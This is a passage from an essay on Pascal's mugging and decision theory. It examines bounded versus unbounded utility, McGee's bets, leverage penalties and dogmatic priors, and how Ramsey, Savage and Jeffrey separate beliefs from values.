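The test works only for people who maximise expected utility and don't become more sceptical as the offer rises. A commenter on a later defence of bounds described someone who values saving a billion people for certain 1,000 times as much as saving a million, but gives almost no weight to a one in a million chance of saving the billion. That person would refuse the mugger because of their decision rule, while someone else might refuse because they think large claims are less likely to be true. Mennen can reply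 to the second person that most of us would stop giving the mugger a probability of 1/3^^^3 after he had torn open the sky, but he has no similar reply to the first.

### Good bets that always lose

That later defence, *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (October 2025), begins with an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. He showed that an agent with unbounded utility can accept an infinite series of bets that each look favourable, yet be certain to lose overall.

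A simplified version uses a coin tossed until it lands heads. In the first bet, you lose 1 unit of utility if heads comes on the first toss and gain 3 if it comes on the second. In the next, you lose 4 if heads comes on the second toss and gain 12 if it comes on the third. In the one after that, you lose 13 if heads comes on the third toss and gain 39 if it comes on the fourth, and so on. You are half as likely to win each bet as to lose it, but the gain is three times the loss, so each bet has positive expected utility. Yet if you take them all, you always lose exactly 1 unit. If heads comes on the third toss, for instance, you gain 12 and lose 13. With a bounded utility function, the stakes can't keep growing, so the series has to stop, and you can then come out ahead by winning the last bet.

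Nobody has time to make infinitely many bets, but McGee replies that it would be surprising if we could be rational only because we make finitely many choices. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* concedes that this reply is "more poetic than satisfying".

A commenter compares the argument to the sum -1 + 2 - 3 + 4 - 5 + 6 and so on. If we pair the terms from the start, every pair equals 1 and the sum seems to be plus infinity. If we set aside the first term and pair the rest, every pair equals -1 and the sum seems to be minus infinity. We conclude only that some series don't converge, not that there is a largest whole number.

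Another commenter would allow unbounded utility as long as large worlds are unlikely enough. The author replied that this requires a very strange prior, one that penalises large numbers just for being large. The argument about bets therefore becomes another argument about the prior.

The author relies more on introspection. When the author tries to imagine better and better utopias, they seem to approach an optimum, whether the improvement comes from adding happy people or from making one person happier. By contrast, someone who valued only paperclips could always improve the world by the same amount again by adding more of them. The author doesn't claim that everyone's values are bounded, and is curious how many people's are.

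One commenter found this the most persuasive part, but wondered whether it just reflects how quickly people get used to pleasure, and whether suffering might still have no limit. Another worried about "utility death", in which anyone who approaches the maximum cares less and less about each new thing until they stop caring at all. This worry confuses utility with enjoyment. Someone near the maximum can enjoy breakfast as much as ever, but won't take much of a risk to make the world better still.

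### Where should the limit be?

The same commenter asked how anyone could find their bound. If it is low enough to matter in practice, it looks like scope insensitivity, the common mistake of caring about as much for 20,000 birds as for 2,000. If it is so high that writing it down takes up-arrows, it makes no practical difference. The author answered that the bound is far above what humanity can hope for if artificial intelligence turns out well, but not wildly higher.

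There is a lot of room between the commenter's two options, because probabilities shrink so quickly as stories get more complex. Suppose M is worth 10^80 lives, roughly what the reachable universe might support, and five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life. M/c is then 10^83, and a story fails if it needs just 276 extra bits. A mugger's 1,000-bit story therefore still fails, even though the agent can care about every life in the reachable universe. The bound also doesn't require the agent to be scope insensitive about birds. Mennen accepts that a smooth utility function is nearly linear over small enough changes, so saving 20,000 birds can be worth almost exactly ten times as much as saving 2,000.

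Less exotic muggers are harder to stop with a bound. Balfour's mugger offered a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives. If the agent values each of those lives equally, M is at least 10^16 lives and the threshold is at most 10^-19, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will refuse. To be sure of refusing, it would need to value all those lives together at less than a trillion times the value of one life. A bound that stops this mugger also changes how much the agent values humanity's future when there is no mugger.

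The exact height of the bound will look arbitrary, but preferences often do. Nobody has to justify liking one apple as much as two oranges. We can also measure M/c for an agent that maximises expected utility, by finding the lowest probability at which it would pay five dollars for a chance to replace the worst possible outcome with the best one. If that probability is one in 10^30, M is 10^30 times the value of five dollars. A bound is less arbitrary than a threshold below which the agent ignores probabilities, because the agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly at c/M. When a probability falls below c/M, the agent becomes unwilling to pay five dollars but may still pay four.

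### Close to the limits

A LessWrong commenter imagined that 3^^^^3 people are being tortured and that you can save 1,000 of them by getting off a very comfortable couch. Suppose your utility is the sum of a bounded term for the victims and a term for your own comfort. With so many victims, saving 1,000 hardly changes the first term, so you stay on the couch.

Part of the problem is that this bounds only the victims' term. We could instead combine lives and comfort in one unbounded score, in which 1,000 people count for far more than a couch, and then squeeze the whole score into a finite range. Squeezing doesn't change the order of the scores, so you get up if you are certain the victims exist. But if you think there is a one in a trillion chance that they don't, you stay on the couch, because your comfort counts in full if they don't exist, while 1,000 lives count for practically nothing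 if they do.

The commenter preferred to calculate the difference between two options and then bound that difference. This fails with three options because your preferences can become circular. Suppose saving a million people already counts for nearly 1, the maximum, and requires a sacrifice of 0.6 on the same scale. You would rather save a million people than nobody. By the same reasoning, you would rather sacrifice another 0.6 to save two million than save only one million. But compared directly with saving nobody, saving two million still counts for at most 1 and requires a sacrifice of 1.2, so you would rather save nobody.

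A limit on how bad things can get also makes long shots more attractive during a catastrophe. Suppose the badness of n deaths is 1 - e^(-n/k), where k is a billion, and ten billion people are about to die. Saving five billion of them for certain would improve expected utility by about 0.007, whereas a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone would improve it by about 0.01. The agent therefore takes the 1 per cent chance and will probably let everyone die, a choice that would horrify most people.

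Even without a catastrophe, a bound on the total can make an agent reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose each person prefers an even chance of 110 more years or none to a certain 50. If one coin toss decides for the whole population, an agent whose utility is near its upper bound may choose the certain 50 years, because doubling an enormous total adds so little utility. This choice violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option with better prospects for everyone is better.

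These are drawbacks of being timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. Some people would accept them for their own lives but not for other people's. One LessWrong commenter saw compelling arguments that personal utility is bounded, but none that moral catastrophes are. Another replied that there is no true ethical utility function for us to get wrong, and that the moral part of your utility function just reflects how you care about other people and needn't be linear.

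### A mugging for agents with bounds

In 2012, a LessWrong writer constructed a mugging that works even when utility is bounded. Suppose you give a life of a billion years 80 points, a googol years 99 and a googolplex years 99.9. A life of 4^^^^4 years gets very slightly less than 100 points. A mugger who promises you 4^^^^4 years can't offer more than 100 points, so you ignore him.

Suppose that you really have lived for 4^^^^4 years, in a universe that can support TREE(100) years of fun. (TREE is a combinatorial function that grows so fast that 4^^^^4 is negligible beside TREE(100).) A stranger tells you that your long life is an illusion, and that you are only a billion years old and live in a convincing simulation. He says that for five dollars he will use his powers from outside the simulation to extend your life to a googol years.

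He is almost certainly lying. But if he isn't, paying him takes you from 80 points to 99. If he is lying, you lose almost nothing by paying, because you keep the years you have already lived, and the whole of the future can add only the tiny amount that separates you from 100. Say this amount is 1/4^^^4 of a point. If his story has a probability of 2^-1000, paying brings an expected gain of about 2 × 10^-300 points, which is far more than five dollars could be worth to you, so you pay.

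The threshold is still c/M. The bound fixes M at 100 points but puts no lower limit on c, which is now almost zero. You would also lose far more than five dollars, because by the same reasoning you should spend nearly everything you have looking for a way out of a simulation you don't believe in, and give up most of the years your universe can really provide.

A commenter suggested counting only the years still to come, so that you have 100 points at stake however long you have lived. But you expect an enormous future, so five dollars would still be worth almost nothing to you. Another commenter noticed that this function would make you put things off forever. If 50 more healthy years are worth 90 points, everything after that is worth at most 10. You would accept days in bed later in exchange for a few free days now, and when the later days came, you would make the same trade again.

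A different repair is to spread the points over many scales, so that there is always something left to gain at each. You could reserve some points for an ordinary human lifespan, some for billions of years, some for the largest finite numbers that mathematicians can describe, and some for living forever. You could also award points for achieving a good share of whatever the laws of physics turn out to allow. But as the writer pointed out, someone in a universe that could support 2^(3^^^3) years of life would then worry more about a tiny chance of TREE(100) years than about living the years available. On reflection he was inclined to accept this, because in a universe that large, even a minute fraction of the resources would be enough for an unimaginably long and happy life.

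For selfish agents this mugging is much less damaging than the original, since it affects only people who have already had almost everything they want. But altruists could face it now. Suppose an agent's utility depends on the number N of happy people in the whole universe and equals 1 - e^(-N/k), where k is 10^30. If there are 10^40 happy people in other galaxies, each additional life here is worth e^(-10^10) times what it would be worth without them. An agent that gives a small universe a probability of only 10^-20 will still base its decisions almost entirely on what would be best if the universe were small, so a mugger could influence it with a story about small universes.

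### Description, correction or patch

If our values were bounded all along, the only mistake was to describe us as having unbounded utility, and neither the prior nor the decision theory was at fault. The LessWrong user who appealed to the axioms takes this view: we don't choose our preferences, and a utility function only encodes them, so we don't choose whether it is bounded. This view fits people who would turn down a genuine lottery ticket with a 2^-1000 chance of saving any number of lives, and wouldn't feel that they had missed an opportunity.

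A bound might instead correct values that really were unbounded. Someone might believe that each life matters as much as the last, and then learn from Savage's axioms or McGee's bets that no coherent preferences can fit this belief in every possible gamble. The fault would then lie in the utility function. Correcting it would be a loss, because the person would have to care less about some lives than they think they should, even in simple choices where their original values caused no incoherence.

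For other people, a bound would only be a patch, because they still care about every life equally and adopt it just to keep their five dollars. If their prior was bad, it still is, and it still guides every decision in which the probabilities are above c/M. The choice of universal machine can also still matter. With M/c at 10^30, a story that needs 250 extra bits is far too improbable to justify paying the mugger. But another machine could shorten the story by 200 bits, which a 300-bit translator between the machines would allow, and then the bound would no longer rule out paying.

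The honest lottery can help us tell these cases apart. A bounded agent treats a 2^-1000 chance the same whether it comes from a stranger's story or from a lottery it knows to be fair. Some people would refuse the mugger but gladly buy the lottery ticket, so a bound would misrepresent their values. They refuse the mugger because they think his story is much less probable than Solomonoff's prior makes it, so for them the fault is in the prior.

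## Whether a bad decision can count against a belief

People who blame the prior usually start from the decision to keep the five dollars, which they are sure is right, and look for a probability low enough to justify it. The discussion of *Effective Altruism's Implicit Epistemology* on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the complaint that people refuse the mugger because paying seems ridiculous, not because of an independent calculation. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2013 post warned that people who reason this way would refuse even if paying were right.

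### What is up for grabs

A saying on LessWrong is that the utility function is not up for grabs, meaning that an agent shouldn't change its values just because they make the arithmetic awkward. So if someone cares about every life equally and their expected utilities diverge, something other than their values has to change, and the prior is an obvious candidate.

Another commenter on the 2013 post replied that the probability distribution is "even less up for grabs". A utility function is only meant to represent our preferences, so if it makes an agent do things we don't want, we may have written it wrongly. Probabilities are supposed to match the world, and problems with someone's utilities don't change the world. The commenter added that perhaps neither is up for grabs, in which case we should change how we combine them.

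*Against Expected Utility* takes that last option. It calls the probability function "sacred", because two agents with the same knowledge should assign an event the same probability, whatever they want. It warns that other people could exploit an agent with distorted beliefs by offering it bets. It also rejects bounds on utility, and suggests choosing the policy with the highest median outcome instead of the highest mean.

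This warning is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can collect on a bet about victims outside our universe. An agent loses money only if its penalty also distorts its beliefs about things we can check. For example, if it gives a probability of one in a million to something that happens one time in 1,000, it will gladly accept £1 for a ticket that pays £10,000 if the event occurs, and it will lose an average of £9 on each ticket.

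### Does epistemology have to come first?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defends what critics call dogmatic priors. These priors reduce the probability of a scenario in proportion to how much the agent could achieve in it, and assign zero probability to scenarios where the agent could achieve something infinite. The writer admits that this seems backwards, because we should form beliefs by looking at the world and then use them to make decisions. Starting from the decision we want and working back to a belief looks like motivated reasoning.

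The writer answers that we accept Occam's razor on similar grounds. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If we began by treating all 2^100 possible sequences of 100 tosses as equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 1/2, and we could never learn anything from the tosses, however many we saw. To learn, we have to start by favouring some sequences, and we can't defend that by citing the past success of simple theories, because this already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. We favour simplicity because we need to learn, and the writer thinks we may likewise favour modest stakes because we need to make decisions. The writer adds that "we were always doomed anyway" if the world turns out not to be like that.

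The comparison is weaker than it looks, because every agent needs to learn, whatever it values, but only an agent with unbounded utility needs the dogmatic prior, and it could change its values or its decision rule instead. Not everybody is doomed if the prior is wrong, since an agent with bounded utility can still make sensible decisions in a world with enormous stakes. One reader also questioned the defence of Occam's razor. We could learn almost as well with a prior that favours simple theories plus one particular complicated theory, so we can't choose between these priors by appealing to the need to learn.

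Lowering a probability all the way to zero also creates problems. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, consider zero, infinitesimal and extremely low probabilities in Pascal's original wager, and the problems each creates. A commenter on the forum post gives an example for zero in which you wake up in what looks like the Heaven of the Bible, with most of the details right, and thousands of years go by. If you started with a probability of zero that it would last forever, you must still be certain that it will end. One reader replied that insanity would be a likelier explanation. The post's writer found the example a very persuasive case against probabilities of zero, but wasn't sure that even this experience would be convincing evidence that the stay would last literally forever. That doubt may be right, but a prior of zero is a stronger claim, because it rules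 out an eternal stay completely.

One of the two better replies to the charge of motivated reasoning is that our reaction to the mugger may be evidence of what we already believe. When Bostrom's Pascal gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, he is making up a number, and no one can feel the difference between 10^-16 and 10^-300. His reluctance to pay may be better evidence of his beliefs than the number is. If so, lowering the number corrects his report of his belief without changing the belief. But his reluctance could equally be evidence that his utility is bounded, or that he doesn't maximise expected utility.

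The other reply is that a penalty may have grounds unrelated to the decision. One test is whether an agent that didn't care about the victims would also accept the penalty. The leverage penalty passes because it depends on how likely you were to be the person in charge, not on whether you care about anyone else. Manfred's suggestion of dividing each hypothesis's weight by its utility fails the test. A penalty that passes may still be wrong, but the argument for it is about the world.

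A commenter on the 2013 post gives another legitimate reason to doubt important claims. People mention only a few of their thoughts, mostly those that are likely, important or amusing. They will mention an important thought even if it is less likely than a trivial one would need to be, so we should give important claims less credence when we hear them. If people mentioned anything whose probability times its importance exceeded some fixed level, a claim a million times as important could be a million times less likely and still reach us. This is a sensible reason to discount alarming rumours, but it can't justify a probability of 1/3^^^^3, because a mugger who names 3^^^^3 hasn't weighed the claim's likelihood against its importance.

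In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern separates the problem of assessing arbitrary statements from the problem of valuing small chances of large payoffs, but he still judges priors by the choices they lead to. He also describes a case that is a problem for any rule linking probability to payoff alone. A perverse god sends out 1,000 muggers, exactly one of whom will deliver. Once 990 have failed, each of the other ten has a one in ten chance of being genuine, however much he promises. Gwern thinks this argument is weak, since the god might never deliver, but it still shows that what an agent knows about muggers can matter more than the size of the offer.

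### Two agents that always choose alike

If somebody maximises expected utility, we can't tell what they believe just by watching what they do, because a change in their utilities can offset a change in their probabilities and leave all their choices the same.

Let P(w) be the probability of world w, and let U(a, w) be the utility of taking action a in that world. The expected utility of a is

EU(a) = the sum over all worlds w of P(w) × U(a, w)

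Now pick any positive number g(w) for each world. Multiply the world's probability by g(w), and divide every utility in that world by g(w). Each term becomes

(P(w) × g(w)) × (U(a, w)/g(w)) = P(w) × U(a, w)

so the sum is the same as before. The new probabilities may not add up to 1. If their total is a finite number Z, we can divide them all by Z, which divides the expected utility of every action by Z too. The actions stay in the same order, and the agent makes the same choices.

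For example, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a crowded world, where paying would save N = 1,000 lives, and a 99 per cent chance of an ordinary one, where paying achieves nothing. Call the first agent the believer. She accepts these probabilities but cares less about the crowded world. Each life there counts for only 1/1,000, and so does everything else, including her own five dollars. If five dollars is worth c in the ordinary world, we get:

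- Gain from paying: 0.01 × 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01
- Cost of paying: 0.99 × c + 0.01 × c/1,000 = 0.99001c

Now let g be 1/N, or 1/1,000, in the crowded world and 1 in the ordinary one. This turns the believer into a doubter, who values every life at 1 and five dollars at c in both worlds, but gives the crowded world a weight of only 0.00001:

- Gain from paying: 0.00001 × 1,000 × 1 = 0.01
- Cost of paying: 0.99 × c + 0.00001 × c = 0.99001c

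Both agents pay if c is less than about 0.0101. Once we rescale the doubter's weights to add up to 1, he thinks the chance of a crowded world is about one in 99,000, while she thinks it is one in 100.

The same thing happens with 3^^^^3 lives. An agent that applies a leverage penalty and values every life equally thinks there is almost no chance that the mugger is honest. Another agent accepts Solomonoff's 2^-1000 but cares about the fraction of a world's people it saves, so saving all of them counts for 1 however many there are. Each calculates an expected gain of 2^-1000 and keeps its money. We could say the first agent has repaired its prior and the second its utility function, but they make the same choice.

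The argument works only if the agents add up probabilities times utilities. Suppose both ignore any probability below one in 10,000. The believer still counts the crowded world and may pay, but the doubter ignores it and never pays. If a rule treats probabilities and utilities differently, an agent's choices can show which of the two has changed.

### A bet with a fixed payoff

We can also try to tell the two agents apart with a side bet. Each can give up 0.001 units of utility for a ticket that wins a prize worth 1 unit if the crowded world is real. The doubter values the ticket at about 0.00001 units, so he turns it down.

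Whether the believer buys the ticket depends on how she values the prize. If she cares less about each stranger in a crowded world but enjoys her own dinner as much there as anywhere, the ticket is worth 0.01 to her and she buys it. (She then also values her five dollars at the full c in both worlds, so she pays the mugger only if c is below 0.01, almost the same limit as before.) But if everything in the crowded world, including the prize, counts for a thousandth as much, the ticket is worth 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 0.00001 to her, and she turns it down, as the doubter does. We can't tell the two apart by their bets unless some prize has the same value in both worlds.

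Someone also has to be able to settle the bet. This is possible with Mennen's mugger, who opens the sky and then gives the agent a tip about some other proposition, because the agent can bet on the tip. In Yudkowsky's original mugging there is no tip, and nobody can check on the victims.

Mennen's later post, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, adds a complication. In its example, the world is equally likely to contain one person or two, and everyone in it can bet on which. Someone who cares about total winnings should be willing to risk £2 to win £1 on there being two people, because if they are wrong, one person loses £2, and if they are right, two people win £1 each. Someone who cares about average winnings should accept only even odds. They agree on the probabilities but bet at different odds because they have different values. So the total payoff of a side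 bet has to be the same however many people place it.

### How Ramsey and Savage separate belief from value

The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to work out an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices. He began with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If the agent prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't mind whether it gets A on heads and B on tails or the other way round, it must think heads has a probability of 1/2.

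Ramsey can use that coin to measure utilities. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed prize and a toss-up between two others, the guaranteed prize is halfway between them in value. By repeating this, he can build a scale and use it to measure the agent's belief in anything else. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed 60 units and a ticket worth 100 units if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Then the agent must think the chance of rain is 60 per cent.

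Under Savage's method, if you would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows, you count as thinking rain is more likely. This assumes that the prize is worth as much to you in the rain as in the snow. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's method, we would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive.

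Separating belief from value therefore depends on assuming that a prize has the same utility in every world. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every event, but this doesn't guarantee that their utilities are the same. Dividing all the utilities in a world by 1,000 doesn't change their order, so the believer who discounts everything in the crowded world can also satisfy the axioms. Savage's method would then give her the doubter's probability of one in 99,000. She can say she thinks the probability is one in 100, but none of her choices will be evidence that she does.

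In Jeffrey's theory, where agents rank pieces of news by how welcome they would be, the separation of beliefs from values depends on whether utility is bounded. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 20 per cent to a world with utility 1, 20 per cent to a world with utility -1, and the rest to worlds with utility 0. Another agent gives the good world 30 per cent and the bad one 10 per cent, but values them at 2/3 and -2. The two agents rank all news in the same order. For instance, learning that they are in either the good world or the bad one has a value of 0 for both.

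We get from the first agent to the second by multiplying each world's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is the first agent's utility for that world. This would give a negative probability to any world with a utility below -2. If utility is unbounded both above and below, any similar change gives some world a negative probability, so the agent's preferences determine its probabilities exactly. Someone who bounds their utility to escape the mugger can no longer be sure that their preferences determine their probabilities.

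The forum writer appeals to Savage in defence of dogmatic priors, arguing that giving a scenario a probability of zero only describes how one will act and isn't meant to measure a degree of belief. A reader objected that we can't decide how to act by consulting probabilities that come from how we decide to act. The writer replied that evidence still changes the probabilities in the usual way, and that Savage's axioms don't fix the starting probabilities. That defends the dogmatic prior against the charge of incoherence, but if a probability only describes how we act, it can't also justify refusing the mugger.

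### Priors as degrees of caring

Some people think a prior over whole worlds measures how much an agent cares about what happens in each world, rather than what it believes. They hold that every possible world exists, so it makes no sense to ask how likely each one is to be the real one. A commenter on the 2013 post described this as an alternative to Yudkowsky's picture, in which each universe has its own share of existence. Another commenter agreed that the shares were better regarded as part of one's preferences.

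If this is right, we can't object to a leverage penalty on the grounds that beliefs should match the world, because there is no fact for the prior to match. A low weight for the mugger's world means only that the agent doesn't care much about it. The agent's weight for a world and its utilities within that world both express what the agent values, and only their product affects its choices. Whether the fault is in the prior or in the utility function then becomes a question about how to write down a single set of preferences.

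Mennen considers such preferences when the weights of all experiences, anywhere, add up to 1. If an agent thinks its own experiences have a weight of 10^-100, nothing can matter more than 10^100 times as much as the agent does. A mugger who claims to control experiences with 3^^^3 times the agent's weight implies that the agent's weight is at most 1/3^^^3, far less than it thought. The total weight at stake still can't exceed 1. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of the agent's own weight, or 10^-103, the agent refuses whenever the probability that the mugger is right is below 10^-103. A story that needs 1,000 extra bits is far less probable than that. This is the arithmetic of a bounded utility function, even if the weights are called a prior.

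Mennen finds these preferences hard to accept unless the weights measure something real. He asks why he should care more about an experience in one part of the universe than about the same experience elsewhere if there isn't in any sense more of it. He also sees no strong reason to think such real weights exist, so we would still have to decide what to care about if they don't. A commenter replies that if there are infinitely many places, each with infinitely many copies, we can't care about all of them equally, so we need some weighting to have preferences at all.

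This seems right, but people look for a better prior because they want to keep valuing every life equally. Someone who treats a weight of 1/3^^^^3 as how much they care about each of 3^^^^3 people has given up that commitment, which is what made the problem hard.

Even on this view, the agent can't choose every weight freely. Suppose two tickets depend on the same draw, which the agent knows has a 2^-1000 chance of winning. One ticket saves a single life and the other saves 3^^^^3. Whether we call 2^-1000 a belief or a degree of caring, the agent has to use the same number for both tickets, because they win in exactly the same circumstances. If it turns down the larger prize, the explanation must be either how it values 3^^^^3 lives or the rule it uses to choose.
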